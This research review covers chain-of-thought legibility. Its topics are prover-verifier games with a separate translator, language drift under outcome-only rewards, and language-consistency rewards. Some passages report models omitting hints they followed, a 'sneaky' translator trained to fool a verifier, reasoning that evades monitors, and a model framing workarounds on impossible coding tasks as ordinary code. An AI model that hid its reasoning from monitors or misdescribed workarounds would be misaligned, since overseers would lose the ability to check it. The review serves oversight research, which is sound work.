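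The researchers think their estimate is "overly pessimistic" mainly because the prover used the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier. A rough note or a false start might help the prover solve the problem but lower the score the verifier gives. The translator they propose would avoid this conflict. It might also be safer, because rewarding a chain of thought for how it reads could teach a model to hide its intentions.

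The paper didn't test the proposal to use a separate translator. It reported the loss of accuracy only in percentage points, so how much extra computation would make up for the loss is unknown. The prover might recover some accuracy by writing several solutions and letting the trained verifier choose one.

### A fixed solver and a translator

Kim and Lee turned the proposal into a "decoupled" prover-verifier game:

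1. They train a solver with an outcome reward and then freeze it.
2. The solver writes 16 solutions to each training problem.
3. The translator reads the problem and one of these solutions, and writes a new solution. In one role it has to keep the solver's answer, and in the other, sneaky role it has to argue for a wrong answer.
4. The verifier reads the problem and the new solution, and estimates whether the answer is correct.

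The translator and verifier then train in alternating rounds, as in OpenAI's game. The sneaky translator also receives the true answer, like the sneaky prover in Kim and Lee's reproduction of that game. The verifier trains on translations from every round so far, and each round has twice the weight of the one before.

Kim and Lee call the first role "faithful", but they mean only that the translator keeps the same final answer. "Answer-preserving" is more precise, because a translator can keep the answer while changing all the reasoning.

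Because the solver will sometimes be wrong, the game uses Kim and Lee's looser definition of completeness, which doesn't require every answer to be correct. Suppose the solver gets 57 of 100 problems right. The system is complete if the verifier accepts all 57 correct translations, and sound if it rejects the other 43, so that a user could trust every answer it accepts.

This definition doesn't measure how often the system is right. A translator that never gave a correct answer would satisfy it, since the verifier would have no correct solutions to accept. Accuracy therefore depends on the solver, and researchers have to report it separately.

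### The theorem and the reward used in practice

Let t be the answer-preserving translator's solution and u the sneaky translator's. As before, v is the verifier's score and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let k(t) be 1 if t has the same answer as the solver and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over all problems, the utilities are:

- verifier: −½ loss(v(t), c(t)) − ½ loss(v(u), c(u))
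- translator: ½ r(v(t), k(t)) + ½ r(v(u), 1 − c(u))

The main change from OpenAI's game is k(t), which rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer whether or not that answer is correct. As in OpenAI's game, the conditions on r put fitting the role ahead of the verifier's score.

By the theorem, the players are in a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the system is complete and sound. Suppose these conditions hold. The translation then gets the top score of 1 when the solver is right and 0 when it is wrong. The translator can't improve on the 0, because any other argument for the same wrong answer would also score 0, and changing the answer would score even lower. The sneaky translator can't get a wrong answer accepted, and the verifier makes no mistakes, so no player gains by changing its strategy. The proof of the converse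 mostly follows OpenAI's, but also shows that a translator that had changed an answer could score higher by keeping it.

Outside this ideal equilibrium, the utility rewards the answer-preserving translator for fooling the verifier when the solver is wrong, just as it rewards the sneaky one. Kim and Lee acknowledge this problem in their proof. Their experiments use a different reward, which reverses the sign of above-average scores when the solver is wrong.

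For each problem and role, the translator writes four solutions, and the training program rescales their scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose all four keep the solver's answer and have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 before rescaling.

| Verifier's score | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
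| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The reversal discourages the most convincing arguments for a wrong answer, but it doesn't reward the translator for making the error easy to see. The two least convincing translations still get the lowest rewards. With only four solutions in a group, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one. The highest reward goes to a translation only slightly more convincing than average.

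This reward also violates both of the theorem's conditions. A higher score can earn a lower reward, and an unconvincing translation that keeps the answer gets the same −2 as one that changes it. The theorem therefore doesn't predict what this training will produce.

### Whether the tax has gone

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for both the solver and the translator and compared them with the prover from their reproduction of OpenAI's game. They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems.

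| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator, using the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the difference in accuracy was one problem out of 1,024. Kim and Lee conclude that their method trains stably without a legibility tax.

But a translator can keep the solver's accuracy by copying its answers. The prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A program that printed only this answer would score 57.0%. The accuracy figures therefore show that the translator learned to follow the instruction, and the case for the method depends on whether the translator's solutions are easier to check.

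The evidence that the translator's solutions became more legible is thin. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. With an even smaller verifier, they saw little improvement in legibility.

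The paper's printed example also raises doubts. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. Before the game, the translator's version is wordy but includes both calculations. After eight rounds, it states that 42 books went out yesterday, calculates 126 for today and then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

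Kim and Lee describe this solution as getting "straight to the point", but it leaves out the step that produces the answer. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but ends with 126. A reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the missing addition. The addition is easy here, but leaving out steps would be a serious fault in a harder problem. The verifier may have rewarded brevity, or it may have been able to do the sum itself.

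The solver's version was already readable, so the translator had no legibility problem to fix in this example. In OpenAI's experiment, the model trained only for correctness eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions. A better test would give the translator solutions like those and measure whether people can judge the translations more accurately than the originals.

The ordinary prover may also be a poor baseline. It gained 12.7 points over the base model, about a quarter of the solver's gain, while OpenAI's prover achieved half, possibly because Kim and Lee started with a much weaker model. The prover also restarted from the original weights each round, so it had to learn to solve the problems and convince the verifier within a single round, whereas the solver was trained separately for correct answers.

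The ordinary prover also wrote its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this may be another main cause of the accuracy loss, and suggest letting the prover write a chain of thought before the proof, as many reasoning models already do. If a single model trained this way could match the solver's accuracy, a separate translator might be unnecessary. Kim and Lee didn't run this comparison.

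All the models in the study are small, date from 2023 and 2024, and solved only grade-school problems. There appears to be no independent replication. Shao and colleagues trained a far stronger model to write proofs for a learned grader, without a separate translator. Its competition results show that a model can perform very well while being rewarded for complete, rigorous explanations. But they don't show how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because there is no matching model trained for correctness alone. The highest scores also took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and then went through up to 16 rounds of refinement.

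Even if a translator preserves accuracy, it requires extra computation, which Leike measures as a tax. Kim and Lee's translator is as large as the solver and writes a second solution to every problem. If the two solutions are equally long, the system needs about twice as much computation as the solver alone, a tax of roughly 100%. A developer could reduce this by translating only the solutions that someone wants to check.

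### What a reader of the translation misses

With a separate translator, people by design check a different text from the one the solver wrote to find the answer. They can still use the translator's text to check the answer, but not to find out why the solver chose that answer.

Kim and Lee's prompt instructs the translator to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward only checks the answer. If the solver reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out, the translator can earn a high reward by writing a sound derivation, and the reader won't learn about the errors. If the solver copied the answer from a key, the reward gives the translator little incentive to mention the copying, since the verifier was trained to judge worked solutions.

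A similar omission can occur when one model writes both the reasoning and the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied 452 cases in which a hint about the expected answer had influenced OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In 447 of them, the private reasoning showed that the model followed the hint, but the answer text didn't mention it.

Using a separate translator keeps the verifier's reward from shaping the solver's reasoning. Developers can save that reasoning and search it for signs of misconduct, which is part of why Kirchner and colleagues proposed a translator. But the reasoning may still be hard to read, and developers can't rely on the translation instead, because it may leave out what they are looking for.

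### Checking the rewrite against the original

Other researchers have built systems that rewrite a solution before checking it, mostly to make the checking more reliable. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split a finished proof into short modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the earlier results the module relies on are correct.

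Barkallah and colleagues want to find errors in the original proof, so the rewritten version has to preserve them. This is a much stricter requirement than keeping the same final answer. If the translator corrected a mistake without flagging it, the checker would approve a faulty proof. They acknowledge that the rewrite may not match the original, and add an optional step in which a model compares the two texts and corrects any differences.

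In one example, a proof shows that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later module treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. This doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. The checker catches the error because the module has to state the earlier result it relies on.

The researchers compared the rewriting method with asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge the original proof directly. On 200 AI-written competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but rewriting raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, rewriting found substantially more errors than direct judging. Rewriting seems to help most with long proofs, which fits the researchers' explanation that models make more mistakes when they read a long text at once.

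*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) uses a stricter format. One model solves a problem and another rewrites the solution as a series of steps, each showing what is known so far. Every change between steps needs a cited result, a calculation or a fact from the problem to justify it. Separate language models then check each justification. Under this rule, the translated library solution should fail, because nothing justifies the change from 126 to 168.

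On 185 expert-level problems, Theoria approved 105 solutions, of which 91.4% were correct. It did not approve the other 80. Requiring solutions to be checkable therefore left questions unanswered rather than making the answers less accurate. Models that judged whole solutions were about as precise when they approved a similar number, but they made mistakes on different problems.

The format had a clearer advantage when Saldivar and Slivinski planted errors in 95 proofs. The step-by-step judges caught 94.7% of the faulty proofs, compared with 83.2% for a judge that read each proof as a whole. Most of the difference came from unstated assumptions, where the step-by-step judges caught 90.6% and the whole-proof judge caught 62.5%. The two approaches did equally well on arithmetic errors, which are visible in either format. Both can miss a misreading at the start, such as taking "at most" to mean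 "at least", if every later step follows correctly from it.

*VeryTrace* (2026) translates reasoning into a small formal language so that a program can run the calculations. The other parts still need a separate audit, but the language requires their premises and conclusions to be in a standard form.

Fully formal proofs allow a stronger guarantee because a computer can check them. Models trained to write proofs in Lean, a formal language, often produce correct but extremely long ones. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a 4,357-line proof for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, about 16 times as long as the version in ordinary language. They trained a second model to shorten such proofs. Lean checks every attempt, and the system keeps the original if no shorter version is valid, so shortening can't make a correct proof wrong.

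The method shortened proofs by an average of 87% on one set of problems and 57% on a harder one. Gu and colleagues did not test whether people understood the shorter proofs better, and a short proof can be harder to follow if it leaves most of the steps to Lean's automatic commands. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better at proving new theorems than one trained on the originals, so simplifying a model's training data may sometimes improve its performance.

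## How reasoning text drifts when only answers are rewarded

Kim and Lee train their solver only for correct answers, which can move a model's reasoning away from the way people write. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) call this language drift, meaning new uses of language that are non-standard or ungrammatical and occasionally illegible to people. Researchers disagree about how common it is and what causes it, partly because the best-known survey probably used a faulty copy of one model.

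### From mixed languages to nonsense

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was an early example of drift, but mixed text can still make sense. For example, a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, sometimes writes the Chinese for "at least" in an English line where the English phrase would go. Sullivan and Koller are unsure how far this counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages.

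Models mix languages more on harder tasks. Researchers found this across 15 input languages, seven levels of difficulty and 18 subjects, using the entropy of the languages in each chain of thought. Entropy is zero for text in one language and rises as the mixture becomes more even. For example, text that is 90% English and 10% Chinese has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while an even split has 1 bit. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, which suggests that the models fall back on these two as working languages. (Training can also make a model abandon the user's language for English, a problem that language rewards address.)

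Some models keep to English but use words oddly. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and on difficult science questions it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. Readers can still follow some passages if they know what the odd words mean, such as "watchers" for the people overseeing the model. Meanings can also shift even when the words are ordinary. Sullivan and Koller show a small model confusing the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

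Nonsense tokens have no apparent connection with the text around them. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where "benzyne" would make sense. Its text later broke down into unrelated words and fragments of several languages before it gave an answer.

Other reasoning becomes compressed. On long logic puzzles about events named after animals, V3.2 starts in nearly complete sentences. Later it drops verbs, omits the spaces after commas and shortens "Dog" to "Dg". Replies to users can be compressed in a similar way. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

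### What an outcome reward permits

Sullivan and Koller measure drift by comparing the model's writing with human writing. Let P be the probability that a person would write a particular combination of reasoning and answer, and let Q be the probability that the model would:

drift = sum of P × ln(P / Q), averaged over all questions

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It grows without limit as the model stops writing text that people write.

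They prove that an outcome reward sets no limit on drift, because the model can replace its reasoning with any text that leads to the same answers and still receive the same reward. Training on worked examples does set a limit, because the model has to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer. The limit may be high if the examples themselves are unlike ordinary human writing.

Under another of their theorems, any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make the reasoning of the most advanced models easier to monitor without harming performance. But their measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people add 36 and 59 with the usual written steps, then answer 95 in 90% of cases and 85 in the other 10%. A model that writes the same steps but answers 95 in 99% of cases has a drift of 0.14. At 99.9%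 its drift is 0.37, and as its accuracy approaches 100% its drift grows without limit, although its reasoning is just as readable.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this is still language drift because the text's meaning has changed if it led people to a wrong answer but now leads the model to the right one. This change may be a problem for a monitor, but it doesn't establish that clear reasoning lowers accuracy. They haven't tested the theorem experimentally or shown how much drift a useful level of accuracy requires.

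### A survey of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tried to measure how common illegible reasoning is. He gave 14 models difficult science questions with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten were reasoning models, including R1, R1-Zero, six Claude models and Alibaba's QwQ. GPT-4o graded the reasoning in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. A score of 3 meant the text was somewhat condensed, and a score above 5 meant it was hard to monitor.

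Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, then returned to clear language for the final answer. R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero 4.59. DeepSeek-V3, which both were trained from, almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. The text was less legible late in a chain of thought and on harder questions. According to the paper's abstract, larger models tended to be less legible within the same kind of training, but Jose has also described size as mostly unrelated to legibility.

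Jose then tested whether QwQ used its illegible text. He cut off each chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer using only the text before it. Accuracy fell by 53%. He has also described the result as a 36% increase in wrong answers. If every answer is marked either right or wrong, both figures are consistent with accuracy falling from about 40% to 19%.

The cut also removed any useful work that came later. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by writing "6 + 9 = 15, marinade marinade, carry 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9". Cutting the text at the first "marinade" removes the carry, so the model may get the sum wrong even if the odd words did nothing.

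Jose also took 100 samples per question from QwQ and compared the legibility of each chain of thought with whether its answer was correct. Clearer reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. The average correlation was 0.061, so the illegible reasoning was no more effective than ordinary language.

### The rerun

Many companies host open models such as R1, and they don't always configure them correctly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that misconfiguration had affected the survey. In his experience, R1 usually reasoned in fluent prose, but a badly configured server could make it produce "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words, in both its reasoning and its replies.

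Jose's R1 requests had gone to a host called Targon. The rerun used Jose's code and the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each, but sent the requests to another host, Novita.

| Result for R1 | Original host | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
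| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The paper itself gives 29.4% for scores of 7 or more, which nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from the original data.)

With about 300 attempts, the small rise in fully correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in wrong answers is harder to explain that way. Answers improved most on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. On those with an average score of at least 7, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

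Both hosts seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so this setting probably doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek's own service no longer offered R1, which left no official version to compare them with. But a configuration error is more likely to damage a model than to improve it, so the more accurate copy is the better guide to how R1 reasons.

Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He added that the judge had sometimes given high scores to reasoning that was hard to follow but still legible. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and detecting it with a language model. Scores can differ between judges, and a judge may penalise Chinese words that make sense in context.

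The high rate of illegibility reported for R1 is therefore no longer supported, and the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. The QwQ experiments haven't been rerun in the same way. Jose thinks their results depend less on the host but isn't confident. In a separate test, a researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought and sampled new answers. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

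The Claude models' clear reasoning doesn't show what an outcome reward does by itself. Anthropic rewarded the chain of thought directly in earlier models, and later models first learned from the earlier models' reasoning.

### Producing drift in small models

Other researchers deliberately tried to produce illegible reasoning. They took two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from R1's outputs, and trained them further on mathematics problems. They varied three kinds of pressure: randomness, length and distance from the original model.

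Randomness had the clearest effect. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words, to 1.5 during training and added a small reward for less predictable text. On grade-school problems, accuracy stayed level or rose in several runs while the models wrote more and more stray words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". They wrote little or no nonsense at a temperature of 1.3 or without the extra reward. On a larger set of problems, the high temperature alone produced nonsense, and the trained model still wrote some when the researchers returned the temperature to 1.

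The model seemed to have learned to ignore the stray words, and the necessary calculations remained readable between them. Sometimes a strange token replaced a name or an introductory phrase, but the solution didn't depend on it.

Rewarding the model for moving away from its original writing style often produced a similar result. The model would solve the problem normally, then add hundreds of repeated punctuation marks or random tokens at the end. This easily earned the extra reward without disturbing the solution. At a low temperature, the text often stayed fully legible.

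Limits on length did not produce a secret shorthand either. When asked to use 10 tokens, one model used about 270 and kept almost all its accuracy. In a longer run with a target of 50, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and tried to produce exactly 50 tokens. Gradually lowering the target gave responses of about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

These experiments used unrealistic settings and small models. The researchers judged the role of the nonsense by reading examples. They didn't compare training on the original outputs with training on copies without the nonsense. Over a longer run, a model might learn to use tokens that began as noise.

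Sullivan and Koller used more ordinary settings and found milder drift. They trained versions of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, some with an outcome reward and others by imitating worked solutions. Other models tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the versions trained with an outcome reward produced reasoning that was harder to follow, even when compared with imitation-trained versions of similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference.

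The researchers attribute this to how new the task was to each model. The original Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, so it mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve very few and had to develop new behaviour, which may have led them to use language in new ways. This is plausible, but with only three models and one dataset, other differences between the models could also be responsible. The drift was also much milder than in the strangest reasoning from large models.

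Models from separate Llama and Gemma runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than imitation-trained models did, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. If this holds for larger models, a second model trained on the same tasks wouldn't necessarily be a good monitor.

### Shorthand, residue or a faulty server

A faulty server probably explains most of R1's nonsense. It is a poor explanation for o3, because OpenAI runs that model itself.

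V3.2's training penalized long reasoning, so some of its odd text could be useful shorthand, but its abbreviations often save no tokens. For example, "Dog" is one token for V3.2 and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and a version with the full words took 89.

V3.2 is more likely to be imitating human notes. It has written a Chinese phrase whose last character was wrong but pronounced the same as the right one. That mistake is easy to make when typing Chinese phonetically, which V3.2 doesn't do. Its terse style may therefore also come from people working quickly, in which case a person could learn to read it.

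Another possibility is that odd text is just left over from training. An outcome reward reinforces a stray word in a correct solution as much as the calculation beside it. This explanation fits the small-model experiments and the lack of a clear link between legibility and correctness in QwQ.

Residue may still help the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that meaningless filler tokens raised some advanced models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, in which it can do computation that the token doesn't describe. Removing nonsense could therefore lower accuracy even if the nonsense contained no hidden message.

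Some of the strange text in o3's reasoning may come from safety training. According to a researcher who studied that reasoning, the heavy repetition of words such as "disclaim" appeared mostly after this training, which acted directly on the chain of thought. Earlier versions repeated themselves less but already used words with unusual meanings. Rewarding only answers may therefore explain the shifts in meaning better than it explains the repetition.

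### Newer OpenAI models

Language mixing increased in at least one newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, described in the model's system card, about 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. Some may therefore be sensible substitutions, while others may be a sign that the model is stuck.

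Missing text was a larger problem than strange text in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which another model read Astra's reasoning to detect specified behaviours. This monitor did worse than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, less informative and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, though it remained on some tasks.

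Wording played a smaller part. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented its own as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

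## Rewards for keeping the reasoning in one language

A language-consistency reward is an extra training reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, usually the user's. DeepSeek introduced one for R1 after R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. A model trained for correct answers can also switch entirely from the user's language to English, and someone who reads only Ukrainian or Thai then can't check its reasoning. A strong enough reward usually prevents this, but estimates of the resulting drop in accuracy range from almost nothing to 18 percentage points.

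### Three ways to calculate the reward

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the simplest version, which counts words:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is French, a chain of thought with 180 French words out of 200 gets a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the model's other rewards for general questions, mathematics and programming.

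*Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning models, uses a small fixed bonus for keeping to one language. A response in the right format earns 0.1, a correct answer adds 0.9, and the model gets another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. A program strips out formulas and code, and a classifier then identifies the language of each part. To give the model practice in other languages, Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.

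Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, considered such bonuses too weak and used a strict penalty to train their model, M-Thinker:

- reward = −1 if the format is wrong, or if the reasoning or answer is not entirely in the user's language;
- reward = correctness × (1 + alignment) otherwise.

The correctness score is either 1 or 0. The alignment score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the intermediate results match those in one of the model's own correct English solutions to the same problem. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges the match.

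DeepSeek's and Mistral's rewards are additive, so a correct answer still earns its full value if the reasoning is in the wrong language. M-Thinker's reward is gated, so an answer can earn a reward only if the response passes the language check. The table shows the reward for a well-formatted response to a French problem. The DeepSeek column assumes a correct answer is worth 1 and leaves out the format reward.

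| Response | DeepSeek | Mistral | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in French | 2 | 1.1 | 1 to 2 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong, in French | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |

The three rewards also score mixed text differently. If a tenth of the words in a French solution are English, DeepSeek's formula lowers the reward by 0.1. Mistral's may not lower it at all if the classifier still labels the text as French. M-Thinker's gives −1 if the detector identifies the second language.

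### Why models revert to English

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, call a model's switch to its dominant language "cross-lingual collapse". They translated the GSM8K problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained small models on them with a reward only for correct answers. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems. Its accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell to 0.3%. Both changes happened abruptly, between about training steps 100 and 250.

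In Park and colleagues' explanation, the model's attempts are sampled randomly, so it writes a few in English even when the problem is in Ukrainian. These succeed more often because the model is better at mathematics in English. A correct answer earns the full reward in any language, so training makes English more likely, and the next batch contains more English attempts.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem written in Ukrainian. It writes 12 in Ukrainian and gets 6 right, and it writes 4 in English and gets 3 right. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.88 and each wrong one −1.13. The Ukrainian attempts average −0.13 and the English ones +0.38, so the update favours English even though two-thirds of the correct attempts were in Ukrainian.

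A test of a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, supports this account. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 46.4% of the test problems in both Chinese and English, and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English, while reasoning almost entirely in English. It seems to have learned to apply its English ability to Chinese questions, without getting much better at reasoning in Chinese.

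Park and colleagues conclude that collapse is mild for languages with plenty of training data and severe for those with little, though their results are less consistent than that. Llama collapsed on Ukrainian but kept 84.1% of its words in Thai. A small Qwen model stayed almost entirely in Ukrainian but collapsed on Thai. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained mainly on English, largely stopped using all five languages.

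### How large the bonus has to be

Whether an additive bonus can stop the switch depends on how much better the model is in English. Let p be its chance of solving a problem in the user's language and q its chance in English. If a correct answer earns c and the language bonus is b, attempts in the user's language earn more on average when:

b / c > q − p

For Mistral's reward, b / c is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, so the bonus can make up for a gap of about 11 percentage points.

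If a model solves 75% of problems in English and 60% in French, its English attempts earn an average of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775. Its French attempts earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.74, so training favours English even though every French attempt gets the bonus. If the model could solve 65% in French, those attempts would earn 0.785 and training would favour French. Under M-Thinker's gate, an English attempt always earns −1, so French attempts earn more however large the accuracy gap is.

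Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained two models that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. For the additive version, they gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, as Mistral did. The table gives averages for the five languages on 374 mathematics problems, many from competitions.

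| Model | Reward | In the right language | Correct, in any language | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correctness only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| | With 0.1 bonus | 0% | 46.8% | 0% |
| | M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Correctness only | 0% | 65.9% | 0% |
| | With 0.1 bonus | 76.0% | 56.6% | 43.1% |
| | M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 57.2% | 57.0% |

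These results roughly fit the break-even rule. The difference in accuracy between correctness-only training and M-Thinker's training is a rough estimate of the gap between English and the other languages. It is about 14 points for the small model, where the bonus failed, and 9 points for the larger one, where the bonus mostly worked. Individual languages fit less well. The small model also abandoned Portuguese, even though the gap there was under 7 points.

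The larger model's 76% average also combines very different results across languages. With the bonus, the model kept to Japanese, French, Portuguese and Thai at least 90% of the time, but never to Korean. Before this training, it had kept to Korean on only 0.6% of the test problems, so there may have been too few Korean attempts to reward. The gate can reinforce a rare Korean attempt more strongly, because even a wrong solution in Korean scores higher than a correct one in English. M-Thinker kept to Korean 98.7% of the time.

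A bonus of 0.1 may have been enough for Mistral because its models are much larger and its translated problems were in widely used languages. Mistral also prompted the model to write in the language of the task. The models later reasoned in languages other than the six used for translation.

### Keeping Llama in Ukrainian

Park and colleagues tried several remedies on the Llama model that had switched to English. They trained with two additive rewards. One was 0.5 times the share of words that were Ukrainian, and the other was a flat 0.5 for any response of more than 10 words in which at least half were Ukrainian. In another run, they discarded every attempt that was at least half English and sampled a replacement. They also tried making the sampling less random, and training on a mixture of problems in four languages.

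| Training | Correct answers | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Flat bonus for mostly Ukrainian text | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Discarding English attempts | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| Lower temperature (0.8 instead of 1) | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

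All the remedies kept the reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, but they lowered accuracy compared with training for correctness alone. Llama solved 53.8% of the problems before training, and with either language reward it improved about half as much as it did when trained only for correctness.

Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy the least, although it doesn't reward any particular language. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a model that samples less randomly makes fewer English attempts for training to reinforce. But the loss was larger on MATH500, a set of harder problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 47.6%.

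### What other studies say about the cost

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without its language reward. The model's language consistency fell steadily without the reward but remained stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. *Magistral* reports that Mistral's changes maintained performance on reasoning tasks, but gives no figures alongside that statement.

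Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, controlled the language of a model that was already trained by blocking every token from the unwanted language as it wrote. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages at least once in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems. Many of the switches were short, such as using the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, where the Chinese equivalents take more tokens and are more ambiguous.

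Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, used a prompt to get models to think in a given language. Because models often ignored a plain instruction, the researchers began the chain of thought for them with a sentence in that language stating that the model would think in it as requested. They tested this in 11 languages, including English.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on reasoning written in Greek. The original models they measured never reasoned mainly in Greek, but the fine-tuned ones did so about 98% of the time. They then compared Greek and English reasoning on the same questions, with the final answer in the same language.

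| Study | Model and language | Method | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 7B model | Reward for share of words | Mathematics about the same, programming slightly worse |
| *Magistral* | Mistral's models, several languages | Bonus of 0.1 | None reported |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 3B, Ukrainian | Reward for share of words | 70.9% → 62.5% |
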